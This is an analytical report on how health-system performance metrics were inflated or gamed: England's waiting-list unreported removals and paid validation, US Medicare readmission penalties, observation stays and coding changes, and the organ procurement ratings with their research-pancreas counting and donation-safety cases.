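Hospitals report how many pathways are open, how many started during the month and how many they completed. The starts and completions should account for any change in the size of the list, but they never do. The sum for March 2026 is below, with the lists rounded to the nearest 10,000.

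| Step | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Waiting at the end of February | 7,220,000 |
| Plus clocks started in March | 1,953,170 |
| Minus pathways completed with a hospital admission | 323,687 |
| Minus pathways completed in other ways | 1,387,720 |
| Expected list at the end of March | 7,461,763 |
| Reported list at the end of March | 7,110,000 |
| Unreported removals | 351,763 |

The figure of 351,763 removals is the number needed to make the sum balance. Hospitals did not report it, and errors in the count of new referrals can change it too. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* describes several innocent sources. Hospitals have until the 13th working day of the following month to submit their data. If a hospital discovers in May that a patient began treatment in February, it takes the pathway off the current list, but the monthly count of completed pathways omits it unless the hospital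 later revises that count. Staff may also delete a duplicate, reject a referral to a service they do not provide, or remove someone who missed a first appointment. The total could also include patients whom staff wrongly deleted and who still needed an operation.

Some referrals may never reach the waiting list. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, describe a holding list for electronic referrals that have no appointment yet. The software drops a referral from it after 180 days without action. Hospitals should include these referrals in their returns but do not always, and the number lost this way is unknown.

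### Payments for validation

Validation means checking a waiting list for entries that should not be there. Staff may delete duplicates, ask patients whether they still want treatment, or have a clinician review whether they need it. Hospitals did this long before anyone paid them extra for it. Validation is useful because an out-of-date list makes operations harder to plan and can leave a patient who needs one waiting behind others who don't.

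In 2025-26 the government paid providers for this work, at £33 for each clock stop above an agreed baseline, according to *Surgery*, a written answer to Parliament by the health minister Karin Smyth (2026). A trust with a baseline of 10,000 that recorded 11,000 would earn £33,000. As Smyth described it, the fee did not depend on what the check had found. In January 2025 HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers, had reported concerns that such payments could be "wide open to gaming".

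NHS England paid £32.535 million for validation over the year, through the regional boards that fund local care. At £33 each, that would cover about 986,000 clock stops. Yet the health department told Parliament that it had no central count of the pathways removed through validation. It had only a rough estimate for a "sprint" between April and June 2025, of around 250,000 more removals than in the same period of 2024. It had not estimated the return on the money.

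Neither the number of unreported removals nor the number of completed pathways measures how much paid validation took place. A validated case counts as a completed pathway if the hospital records the result before the monthly deadline, and as an unreported removal if it records the result late. Paid validation can therefore raise either total.

### What brought the list down

Ministers said the list was falling because of extra treatment. Watson and Fisher tested that explanation in August 2025 for QualityWatch, a research programme of two British health charities, the Nuffield Trust and the Health Foundation. In May 2025 hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals, which alone would have made the list grow. It fell by 29,814 that month because of unreported removals. These averaged 244,578 a month over the two years to March 2025, or about 3 per cent of the list.

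Two changes help explain why the list began to fall. Hospitals narrowed the gap between referrals and completed pathways, and removals rose from September 2023 onwards. HSJ's report on the analysis went too far in saying that removals had driven the fall, because they had also occurred in the years when the list was growing, at an average of 281,000 a month before the pandemic.

Sky News tried to separate the two effects in February 2026. It counted 4.6 million unreported removals in the government's first 18 months, compared with 4.3 million in the previous 18. It attributed about 17 per cent of the list's turnaround to the increase in removals and the rest to clinical activity. It also calculated that without the increase, the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000. These results are hard to reconcile. The list had previously risen by just over 400,000, so a difference of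 220,000 would be about 30 per cent of the turnaround and two-thirds of the fall.

NHS England's head of statistics, Chris Roebuck, replied that unreported removals had made up around 15 per cent of removals "for decades" and were lower than before the pandemic. The share has fallen, from an average of 17 per cent before the pandemic to 14 per cent since 2021. But NHS England can calculate it only from October 2015, so the evidence doesn't support "for decades". A steady share wouldn't settle the argument either, because with more than 20 million removals a year, a change of one percentage point is over 200,000 pathways, enough to turn a small rise in the list into a fall.

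Roebuck also credited a record level of operations, tests and scans. The number of completed pathways reached a record in 2025-26, but those that involved a hospital admission fell by 0.8 per cent per working day. All of the growth came from pathways completed without an admission, which rose by 4.3 per cent and include both outpatient treatment and decisions not to treat.

The best comparative evidence comes from Further Faster 20, a programme that sent teams of clinicians to selected trusts to reduce their waiting lists. Healthcare Management's *Think tank* summarises the Health Foundation's analysis of how the trusts' figures changed compared with the year before.

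| Change on the previous year | Trusts in the programme | Other trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Completed pathways | +0.3% | +3.7% |
| New referrals | +1.1% | +2.9% |
| Unreported removals | +26.9% | −3.5% |

The trusts under the most pressure to shorten their lists increased removals far more than treatment. These trusts were not chosen at random, and neglected lists may have contained more errors to begin with. But if these trusts had shortened their lists mainly by treating more patients, their completed pathways should have grown faster than those of other trusts.

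### The jump in March 2026

The NHS reached its interim target in the month it was due, when 65.3 per cent of pathways were within 18 weeks, up from 62.6 per cent in February. Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026) points out that 70 per cent of the progress since April 2025 came in the last two months, when trusts received £120 million in short-term funding. Emergency departments had made a similar burst of effort before a March deadline a year earlier.

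Unreported removals jumped at the same time, from 261,553 in February to 351,835 in March, according to a Press Association analysis in The Independent's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients* (2026). March had two more working days, which explains some of the rise. But unreported removals also rose as a share of all removals, from 14.7 to 17.1 per cent, the highest for two years. Experts quoted in HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* attributed most of the month's improvement to the increase in unreported removals.

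That is easy to confirm for the size of the list. New referrals exceeded completed pathways by about 242,000 in March, yet the list fell by 110,000. If there had been only as many removals as in February, it would have fallen by about 20,000.

The effect on the 65 per cent target depends on how long the removed cases had been waiting. Removing a 40-week-old case raises the percentage, while removing a five-week-old case lowers it. If the 90,000 or so extra removals had stayed on the list and all of them had waited more than 18 weeks, performance would have been 64.5 per cent and the NHS would have missed the target. It would still have missed the target if more than roughly six in ten had waited that long. A proportion that high is plausible because old entries are more likely to be out of date, but the national totals do not include the waiting times of removed cases.

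Some of the improvement was surely real for patients. The number of pathways open for more than a year fell from 122,668 to 94,406 in a month, and part of the extra money paid for evening and weekend clinics. But Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026) notes that the list began to grow again in April. By September 2026 it was back at 7.38 million, and about 2.52 million of those had waited more than 18 weeks, according to the British Medical Association's *NHS backlog data analysis*. About 66 per cent were therefore still within the limit. Every new referral enters the calculation as a short wait, so the NHS can hold its percentage while the number of people waiting grows.

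### What happened to the people removed

NHS England argues that unreported removals closely resemble completed pathways. Its evidence comes from a separate weekly dataset with individual records. Where hospitals gave a reason in 2025, 49 per cent of unreported removals were of patients who had started treatment, compared with 50 per cent of reported completed pathways. Another 23 per cent followed a decision not to treat, and 11 per cent followed a missed first appointment. But hospitals gave a valid reason for only 113,000 cases, out of roughly three million a year, and those cases may not be typical.

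NHS England also matched the records to hospital visits. At least 73 per cent of unreported removals involved some outpatient or inpatient care before or after the removal, compared with at least 87 per cent of completed pathways. If the same share holds for the 3.18 million unreported removals of 2025-26, up to 860,000 had no matching care. Many of these will have innocent explanations, because the match excludes scans and hospitals record some visits late. But the 73 per cent would also include a patient who saw a consultant once and was then removed from the list before an operation.

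The comparison shows a weakness in the government's usual defence. On 9 June 2026 a minister told the House of Commons that more than 85 per cent of removals resulted from patient care and roughly 15 per cent from validation. Six days later, Smyth (2026) stated in another written answer, *NHS*, that validation is not the same as unreported removals, and that completed pathways can include a decision not to treat or a patient declining treatment. In NHS England's figures, only about half of completed pathways with a known reason ended because treatment had started.

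Stuart Andrew (2026), the opposition's health spokesman, wrote to the Office for Statistics Regulation on 15 June with a list of 26 attempts by MPs to get better answers since September 2025. By his count, four received an answer to the question asked, 14 a partial one and eight nothing of substance. Andrew has a political interest in the tally, but the government's replies confirm the main gaps. The department cannot say how many people hospitals wrongly removed, how many of them knew about it, or how many later returned to a list. National guidance requires hospitals to get a clinician's agreement before sending a patient back to the referring doctor, and to write to the patient and the GP, but the government supplied no data on how often they comply. One MP got no direct answer when she asked whether the figures would show a wait of a year or much less for a patient who had waited a year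 and whom repeated validation had confirmed as still needing treatment.

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) had already reviewed the waiting-list statistics in March. It kept their official accreditation but asked for more openness about unreported removals, and NHS England began publishing the monthly totals in April. In its reply to Andrew, the OSR (2026) agreed that the statistics do not clearly separate treated patients from those removed without treatment, and do not identify people who rejoin the list. It wants NHS England and the department to publish more about why pathways end.

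NHS England's *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics* sets out a nine-week drive in the summer and autumn of 2026 to improve the data, and an analysis of the reasons for unreported removals. Regional teams are to encourage hospitals to correct their past counts of completed pathways. With better records, many treatments that were recorded late would be counted as completed pathways. Finding the patients who still needed care would require work more like that in Phoenix, where investigators sampled cancelled referrals and read the patients' notes.

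## Penalties for hospital readmissions in the United States

Since October 2012, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, has paid less to hospitals whose patients are readmitted unusually often. The penalties are meant to encourage hospitals to plan discharges better and explain more to patients and their families. Readmissions fell, but researchers still disagree about how much of the fall was real and whether the penalties led to more deaths.

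### How Medicare works out a penalty

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which at first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. It now also covers chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip and knee replacements, according to *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a guide from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare. The program counts unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge, even if the patient goes to a different hospital with a different illness.

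For each condition, CMS divides a hospital's predicted readmission rate by its expected rate. The expected rate is what an average hospital would have had with patients of the same age, sex and recorded illnesses. The predicted rate reflects the hospital's own results, but the statistical model pulls it towards the average, because a small hospital can have a high readmission rate by chance.

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC 2018), which advises Congress, illustrates the original penalty formula. In its example, a hospital treats 100 patients with heart failure, Medicare's base payment for each is $10,000, and the national readmission rate is 20 per cent. The hospital is expected to have 20 readmissions but has 24, which the model adjusts to 22, so the ratio of adjusted to expected readmissions is 22/20, or 1.10. The two excess readmissions cost $20,000. The formula multiplies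 that by 5 (1 divided by the national rate of 0.20), which makes the penalty $100,000.

If Medicare's base payments to this hospital for all its patients come to $10 million a year, the penalty is 1 per cent. CMS collects it by paying 1 per cent less for every discharge, whatever the patient came in for. Penalties for different conditions add up, but the total cannot exceed 3 per cent, or $300,000 here. The limit was 1 per cent in fiscal year 2013 and 2 per cent in 2014, according to KFF's *Aiming for Fewer Hospital U-turns*.

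Early penalties fell heavily on hospitals that served poor patients. ICD10monitor's *Changes in Readmission Adjustment Factors* explains that CMS has compared each hospital with a peer group since fiscal year 2019. The groups depend on how many of a hospital's patients also have Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. If the median ratio in the example hospital's group is 1.04, the hospital's excess falls from 0.10 to 0.06 and its penalty falls to about $60,000, before a small adjustment to keep the national total unchanged.

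The penalty gives hospitals a strong incentive to avoid readmissions. Under the original formula, each excess readmission in the example costs the hospital $50,000 in penalties and brings in about $10,000. MedPAC has long considered the penalty too high.

### Returns that do not count

When a patient with heart failure comes back breathless twelve days after discharge and spends two nights in a hospital bed, the stay counts as a readmission only if the hospital admits the patient. Keeping the patient "under observation" does not count because Medicare classes it as outpatient care, even though the ward and the nurses may be the same. A visit also does not count if the emergency department treats the patient and sends them home.

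Zuckerman and colleagues (2016) tested whether hospitals were hiding readmissions as observation stays. According to the summary in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022), observation after discharge grew steadily, but the growth did not speed up significantly under the programme. Hospitals where the use of observation grew more also did not see larger falls in readmissions. This is good evidence against deliberate evasion as the main explanation.

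Steady growth in observation stays can still distort a comparison of readmission rates before and after the penalties. Other Medicare policies at the time encouraged hospitals to keep patients under observation instead of admitting them. Auditors refused payment for short admissions, and a later rule discouraged admission for stays of less than two midnights. Sabbatini and colleagues used a 20 per cent sample of Medicare claims, covering 8.9 million hospital stays, to recalculate readmission rates, counting observation stays both as first stays and as returns to hospital. The baseline ran from January 2009 to March 2010, and the penalty period from October 2012 to December 2015.

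| Conditions and method | Baseline | Penalty period | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three penalised conditions, admissions only | 22.14% | 20.65% | −1.48 |
| Three penalised conditions, with observation | 23.32% | 22.66% | −0.66 |
| Other conditions, admissions only | 18.24% | 17.11% | −1.13 |
| Other conditions, with observation | 18.58% | 17.82% | −0.76 |

When observation stays are included, more than half of the fall in readmissions disappears, and the penalised conditions no longer improve more than the others. Observation made up less than 5 per cent of stays for the penalised conditions, but it had a large effect on the result because the fall in readmissions was also small. Among patients who had first been inpatients, the share who came back for observation instead of admission rose from roughly 1.3 to 2.1 per cent, enough to offset about half of the fall.

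The evidence on emergency departments is similar. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* reports fewer readmissions from the emergency department after the programme began, in three states with about a quarter of the country's Medicare patients. Some of the patients who went home will not have needed admission.

### More diagnoses on the form

A hospital can also improve its ratio through the expected rate. If the example hospital's records show more illnesses per patient, the model may expect 21.5 readmissions instead of 20. The same 22 readmissions then give a ratio of 1.02 instead of 1.10. (Recording more diagnoses can also raise payments directly, which is a separate problem.)

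Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) examined 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014. Hospitals in the programme increased the number of secondary diagnoses they recorded by 39 per cent, compared with 20 per cent at control hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, the researchers attributed 63 per cent of the reported reduction in readmissions to how hospitals recorded diagnoses. The researchers could not tell whether hospitals were gaming the programme, had previously recorded too few diagnoses, or were treating sicker patients.

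A year later, Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, found a more mundane explanation. Until 2011 the electronic claim form had room for only nine or ten diagnoses, and in November 2010, 81 per cent of admissions filled every space. CMS encouraged hospitals to switch to a form with 25 spaces by January 2011, and that month 70 per cent of admissions listed 11 or more diagnoses. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed. Patients don't become that much sicker in two months, and gaming would probably have lengthened the shorter lists too.

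The claim form happened to change between the announcement of the programme and the first penalties, just when readmissions seemed to be falling fastest. When Ody and colleagues recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, the extra fall relative to the earlier trend shrank from 1.04 to 0.54 percentage points a year, or by 48 per cent. The longer form also helps explain why recorded diagnoses increased more at hospitals in the programme. Their patients had more illnesses, so the old limit had cut off more of their diagnoses.

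Gaming the risk scores would have been difficult in any case, because they use claims from the previous 12 months and exclude many diagnoses that appear only during the current admission. A hospital would have had to start recording more diagnoses before the patient was admitted.

Even the remaining fall may not be due to the penalties. Readmission rates for the penalised conditions were higher to begin with, so the same proportional fall would lower them by more percentage points. A fall of a tenth, for example, lowers a rate of 20 per cent by two points but a rate of 10 per cent by only one. When Ody and colleagues compared proportional changes instead of points, the penalised conditions and hospitals did no better than the others. They concluded that either the programme had no effect or it reduced readmissions throughout the system by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

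A form that leads every hospital to list more diagnoses does little to reduce penalties overall, because CMS compares hospitals with one another over the same period. A hospital that records more diagnoses than its peers can still benefit. The longer lists misled people who compared one year with another, including those who had to decide whether the policy worked.

The readmission rate for all conditions fell from 16.7 per cent in 2010 to 15.6 per cent in 2016, according to MedPAC, which first published 15.0 per cent and then found an error. This rate is not adjusted for illness, so the longer form cannot explain the fall, although observation stays can explain part of it. MedPAC credits the programme, but Sabbatini and colleagues found larger falls at hospitals exempt from the penalties, and they cite a study that found a similar decline in Canada, which had no such programme. Hospitals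 that depended more heavily on Medicare had more to lose from the penalties, but *Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found that they improved no more than others. The penalties may have reduced readmissions a little, but the evidence for a large effect is weak.

### Evidence for and against extra deaths

A lower readmission rate does not show better care if people who needed a hospital bed died at home. Gupta and colleagues (2018) raised this possibility using a registry of 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. After adjusting for illness, they found that readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0 per cent before the programme to 18.4 per cent in the penalty years, while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2 to 8.6 per cent. The registry contained detailed clinical information, but hospitals joined it voluntarily,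 so Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, doubt that its patients were typical.

In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) used 8.3 million hospital stays from national Medicare claims, so the objection about typical patients does not apply. They divided the decade from April 2005 into four 30-month periods. Two of these came before the programme, which let them test whether deaths rose faster than they had been rising already. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of patients who died within 30 days of discharge.

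| Condition | Before the programme | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | No significant change |

The heart failure death rate in the penalty years was 0.47 percentage points higher than it would have been if it had kept rising by 0.27 points per period. With around 320,000 heart failure stays a year, that is nearly 1,500 extra deaths annually, if the programme caused them. Most of the increase for heart failure and pneumonia was among patients who died without being readmitted. This could happen if hospitals turned away people who needed a bed, or if more dying patients chose to stay at home.

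*Association of changing hospital readmission rates with mortality rates after hospital discharge* (Dharmarajan, Wang and Lin, 2017) compared hospitals. The Hospitalist reports that in 6.7 million stays between 2008 and 2014, hospitals with larger falls in readmissions tended to have slightly larger falls in deaths after discharge. The correlation was weak, but critics had feared the opposite. Such a comparison can miss harm at hospitals that discouraged readmissions without reducing them.

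Khera and colleagues therefore examined all hospitals together. They plotted monthly death rates for Medicare patients from 2006 to 2014 and checked whether the trend changed when the government announced the programme or when it began the penalties. Deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising since 2007, three years before the announcement, and they found no significant change in trend at either date. MedPAC also concluded that the programme had not increased deaths.

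### Why the same records support both readings

The two national studies produced similar estimates but reached different conclusions. In the figures from Khera and colleagues, heart failure deaths after discharge rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement and by 0.010 points a month afterwards. Over 30 months, the difference adds up to 0.18 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.06 to a rise of 0.45. Wadhera and colleagues, who compared period averages instead of slopes, estimated an extra 0.22 points for the same period. They reported a significant increase, while Khera and colleagues found no evidence of one, but the Khera result does not rule out the increase that Wadhera and colleagues reported.

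The change in death rates also depends on whether deaths are counted from admission or discharge. Between 2006 and 2014, the share of heart failure patients who died in hospital fell from 4.3 to 3.5 per cent, while the share who died within 30 days of leaving rose from 7.4 to 9.2 per cent. Some patients who would previously have died on the ward may have died at home or in a hospice instead. When both groups are counted together, the death rate rose from 12.7 to 13.6 per cent, half the increase seen after discharge alone. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission linked to the penalties for any of the three conditions, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the programme caused deaths.

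Hospitals were also admitting different patients. MedPAC found that heart failure admissions per Medicare beneficiary fell by 9.1 per cent between 2010 and 2017, and pneumonia admissions by 21.9 per cent, probably because doctors treated more of the milder cases outside hospital. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are severely ill and 8 of those die, while the 20 milder cases have a death rate of 2 per cent, making the overall rate 8.4 per cent. If the milder cases are treated elsewhere, the hospital death rate rises to 10 per cent, although nobody's care has got worse. Fewer admissions can also reduce readmissions without any improvement in discharge planning. *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* cites work by McWilliams and colleagues which suggests that falling admissions explain much of the decline in readmissions.

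Risk adjustment is meant to account for changes in the mix of patients. Khera and colleagues found that, after adjustment, combined deaths in hospital and after discharge fell for all three conditions. But the adjustment relies on recorded diagnoses, which increased when the claim form got longer. This increase exaggerated the fall in readmissions and could also have hidden a rise in deaths. MedPAC accepts that it accounts for some of the fall in adjusted deaths. Khera and colleagues reply that deaths after discharge followed a similar path with and without adjustment, so increased recording is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

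Whether the programme amounts to reward hacking depends on these deaths. There is little sign of harm to heart attack patients, but the evidence for heart failure is inconclusive. Medicare claims do not routinely include the cause of death or what patients wanted at the end of life, and, as with England's four-hour target, there was no comparison group of similar hospitals.

### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

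The penalties were originally based only on patients whose hospital bills Medicare pays directly. In its rule for fiscal year 2026, CMS decided to include Medicare Advantage patients in the calculations, according to HealthLeaders. These patients, who get Medicare coverage through private insurers, now make up more than half of all Medicare patients.

The next addition is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) summarises a rule of 31 July 2026 under which hospitals will receive confidential estimates of their sepsis results for two years. Those results will affect payment from fiscal year 2030.

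A patient with a serious infection often fits several diagnoses, and the choice among them can change a hospital's figures. MedPAC describes the effect of 2016 guidance that hospitals should record patients with both a flare-up of COPD and a lung infection under COPD. The next year, hospitals recorded 50,000 fewer pneumonia cases and 71,000 more COPD cases. Death rates appeared to rise for both diseases, although the combined rate fell from 14.0 to 13.9 per cent. The reclassified patients were probably less ill than other pneumonia patients but more ill than other COPD patients, so moving them raised the average death rate in both groups.

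In 2019 MedPAC recommended replacing the programme with a broader one that would give hospitals as much reason to prevent deaths as to prevent readmissions. The readmission penalties are still in force, and observation stays still do not count as readmissions. CMS's Excess Days in Acute Care measures add up the days patients spend in observation, in emergency departments and in readmissions during the month after discharge. The 2026 rule adds a version for diabetes and brings Medicare Advantage patients into the existing versions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. But these measures belong to a reporting programme, in which hospitals lose money for failing to submit data, not for poor results.

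## Performance ratings for organ procurement and transplant programs

An organ procurement organisation with poor enough figures can lose the right to operate, whereas an American hospital with a high readmission rate can lose up to 3 per cent of its Medicare payments. These non-profit organisations arrange organ donation after death by assessing potential donors, asking families for consent, organising the removal of organs and looking for a transplant programme that will take each one. The United States has 55 of them, each with a monopoly in its territory. More than 100,000 people are waiting for an organ, according to Healthcare Dive, and surgeons carried out more than 49,000 transplants in 2025.

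Transplant programmes, the hospital departments that operate on recipients, have had a different target, the share of patients who survive for a year. A procurement organisation's figures improve with every organ transplanted, but a transplant programme could protect its figures by turning down riskier organs and patients.

### How the 2020 rule works

Before 2025, CMS had never decertified a procurement organisation. Its old measures relied on each organisation's own count of the deaths that could have led to a donation. The rule published in December 2020, CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2020), replaced them with two rates:

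- Donation rate = people who provided at least one transplanted organ ÷ potential donors
- Transplantation rate = organs transplanted ÷ potential donors, adjusted for age

Potential donors are people aged 75 or under who died in a hospital in the territory from a cause compatible with donation. CMS counts them from death certificates, so an organisation cannot improve its rates by leaving difficult cases off a list, the way staff in Phoenix did.

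Miller, Wood and colleagues (2024) explain in *Impact of CMS Final Rule on Organ Procurement Organization Metrics* that each year CMS compares both of an organisation's rates with the previous year's results for all organisations and assigns it a tier. A shortfall counts only if it is too large to be easily explained by chance. If the two rates fall in different tiers, the organisation receives the worse one.

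| Tier | Result | Consequence at the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not significantly below last year's 75th percentile | Keeps its territory |
| 2 | Below tier 1, but not significantly below last year's median | Must compete for its territory |
| 3 | Significantly below last year's median | Loses its certification |

The first cycle ran from August 2022 to July 2026, according to the Association of Organ Procurement Organizations (AOPO, 2026), which had objected to the measures from the start. Its main complaints, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2020), a health law centre at Harvard, were that death certificates are often inaccurate or incomplete and that the rates should account for potential donors' sex and cause of death as well as their age. The association also wanted credit for donors whose organs were not transplanted. That request has some merit, because a transplant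 programme decides whether to accept a kidney, and that decision affects the procurement organisation's rating. But credit for removal alone would have rewarded procurement organisations for organs that helped no one.

### The pancreas provision

The rule already gave that kind of credit for one organ. The pancreas contains islet cells, which make insulin, and doctors can transplant these cells to treat type 1 diabetes. To encourage this work, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring the government to count pancreases "used for islet cell transplantation or research" when it certifies a procurement organisation. CMS therefore counted a pancreas sent for research as a transplanted organ, and counted a person as a donor even if a research pancreas was the only organ they provided.

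CMS considered giving these pancreases less than full value, but concluded that the law did not allow it. Several commenters on the draft warned that the provision would inflate the transplantation rate. CMS expected little effect. In 2018 there were 579 research pancreases, equal to 1.73 per cent of transplants, and CMS projected a similar share in future.

Miller and colleagues, most of whom work for the national transplant registry, compared the 26 months before the rule's publication with the 26 months after.

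| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research pancreases, share of all counted organs | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Highest share at any one organisation | 10.8% | 20.3% |
| Donors of a research pancreas only, share of all counted donors | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Highest share at any one organisation | 4.9% | 9.0% |

The increase was still under way when the study ended. In the final 12 months, research pancreases made up 7 per cent of counted organs. The share rose at 36 of 58 organisations but fell at 19. Some organisations have no centre for pancreas research in their territory, which may have limited their ability to raise their share.

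When the researchers recalculated the 2021 ratings without research pancreases, six of 57 organisations changed tier. Four dropped, one of them into tier 3. Research pancreases had made up more than 9 per cent of the counted organs at three of those four. The other two moved up from tier 3 to tier 2. Research pancreases made up 1 per cent or less of their count, so they had been facing decertification partly because other organisations were counting so many.

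An invented example shows how. Suppose five organisations each have 1,000 potential donors, and that their results are the same every year.

| Organisation | Organs transplanted | Research pancreases | Counted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| B | 330 | 10 | 340 |
| C | 310 | 0 | 310 |
| D | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| E | 280 | 70 | 350 |

On transplants alone, the median is 310 and C meets it exactly. With research pancreases included, the median rises to 340 and C comes last, although it provides patients with more organs than D or E. E moves from last place to second. Patients receive 1,580 organs either way. The example ignores the allowance for chance, which would spare some organisations just below the median. Another study of the same trend subtracted research pancreases but did not recalculate the cut-offs, so its method can identify the organisations that gained from the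 provision but not those that lost.

### The organisations' defence and the correction

In 2023 four US senators asked ten procurement organisations what had happened to the pancreases they recovered for research. *Operation Transplant*, a Senate Finance Committee staff report from June 2025, gives their answers. The ten recovered 169 research pancreases in 2018 and 1,606 in 2022. They reported that 148 of these went to research on islet cell transplantation, the intended use, in 2018 and 769 in 2022. That research received five times as many pancreases as before, but its share fell from 88 to 48 per cent, and the remainder grew from 21 to 837. The senators had chosen the ten because of concerns about them, so these figures are not typical of the country. Mark Atkinson, a diabetes researcher who works with groups that distribute these organs, said he had not seen a matching increase in researchers'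 need for them.

Many organisations could not say how researchers had used the pancreases, or whether they had used them at all. Some pancreases went to biobanks, which can store tissue for years. OneLegacy in Los Angeles said that it supplied only reputable laboratories and lacked the expertise to judge their research protocols. LifeQuest in Florida said that this was the research institutions' job. Lifebanc in Ohio cited confidentiality agreements with researchers. Other organisations sent full documentation, which suggests that keeping track was possible.

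The organisations also read the rule as covering any pancreas research, which was reasonable until 2024. CMS had written in 2020 that only "bona fide research" by a qualified researcher would count, but had not clearly limited the definition to islet cells. A January 2024 memorandum set that limit and excluded pancreases kept for research that might happen later. A second memorandum in August told organisations to keep proof, but inspectors were still required to check only the number of organs. This was gaming as Tenbensel and colleagues use the term, because it made performance look better than it was, but much of it probably broke no rule.

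Evidence of harm to patients is harder to find. Surgeons transplant few pancreases, and no one has shown that collecting them for research deprived anyone of a transplant. CMS (2026) reports that over four years the number of donors rose by 31 per cent and transplants by 25 per cent, while the number of organisations in tier 3 fell from 24 to 10. Donation had already been growing for about a decade, so the rule did not cause all of this improvement. The fall in tier 3 is also partly a result of the method, because any general increase, including one in research pancreases, puts more organisations above the previous year's median. But if transplants rose, the rule as a whole does not meet the definition of reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues use. Harm is more likely to come later, if a weak organisation keeps its territory or a better one loses its own.

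In January 2026, CMS proposed in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* to stop counting research pancreases in the transplantation rate. In the example above, C would return to the median. However, someone who provides only a pancreas for islet research would still count as a donor in the donation rate, because CMS believes the 2004 law requires it. Organisations would also have to keep records of every organ they procure for research.

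PolicyRisk's *Medicare Tweaks Payment Rules to Boost Organ Transplants* (2025) lists the wider set of revisions as final and taking effect on 4 January 2027. The listing mentions changes to definitions, competition and appeals but not the pancreas, so it is unclear whether CMS kept that part of the proposal. Any pancreas change would come too late to affect the ratings published in 2026, which use data from 2024. CMS (2026) planned to act on the lower tiers only after the revised rule was in force. Procurement organisations have challenged the 2020 rule in several federal lawsuits, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Federal Guidance for Organ Procurement* (2026).

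### Patients who showed signs of life

A more serious accusation against procurement organisations is that they continued with donation while patients were recovering. Preparations can properly begin while a patient is alive, but they become dangerous if they continue after the patient improves. In donation after circulatory death, a family decides to withdraw life support from a patient doctors do not expect to recover. Staff then assess the patient's organs and find recipients. Doctors withdraw support, and surgeons operate only after the heart has stopped and a hospital doctor has declared death. The procurement organisation has no part in that declaration.

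Federal officials allege that this happened in Kentucky in 2021. A man who had overdosed on drugs showed signs of regaining consciousness, and staff from Kentucky Organ Donor Affiliates pressed the hospital to keep preparing him for donation. His organs were not removed, and he survived. The organisation later became part of Network for Hope.

The Health Resources and Services Administration, which oversees the transplant system, then reviewed 351 cases from 2021 to 2024 in which donation had been authorised but did not take place. According to Healthcare Dive, it concluded that at least 28 of the patients may not have been dead when the procurement process began. Reviewers also criticised the organisation's neurological assessments, consent practices and handling of overdose patients. The review does not show how common such cases are in donation generally, because it covered only one organisation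 and only donations that did not go ahead.

The agency ordered corrective measures, but a separate CMS review in May 2026 found continuing problems. On 5 August, the health department that oversees both agencies began to decertify Network for Hope (HHS, 2026). Its chief executive, Barry Massa, said the organisation "strongly disagrees" and would appeal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS announces decertification of Kentucky-based organ procurement organization Network for Hope*. He said it complied with all the transplant network's policies and had introduced a procedure for pausing a donation. The CMS notice ends Medicare and Medicaid payments for its procurement costs from 3 November 2026, but other organisations cannot compete for its territory until any appeal is over. The trade association AOPO (2026) supported holding organisations to the highest standards of patient safety and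 urged the department to explain its evidence publicly.

Network for Hope was the second organisation to face decertification, after the Life Alliance Organ Recovery Agency in Miami in September 2025. CBS News quotes members of Congress who described a patient there "crying and biting on his breathing tube" before clinicians sedated him, withdrew life support and waited for his death. Life Alliance said safe and respectful donation had always been its top priority and it would not appeal.

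Some observers blame the ratings. The New York Times reported in July 2025 on rushed or premature attempts to remove organs and linked them to pressure to increase transplants. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* raised a similar worry in October 2026, after a Florida judge let a rule aimed at poorly performing organisations proceed.

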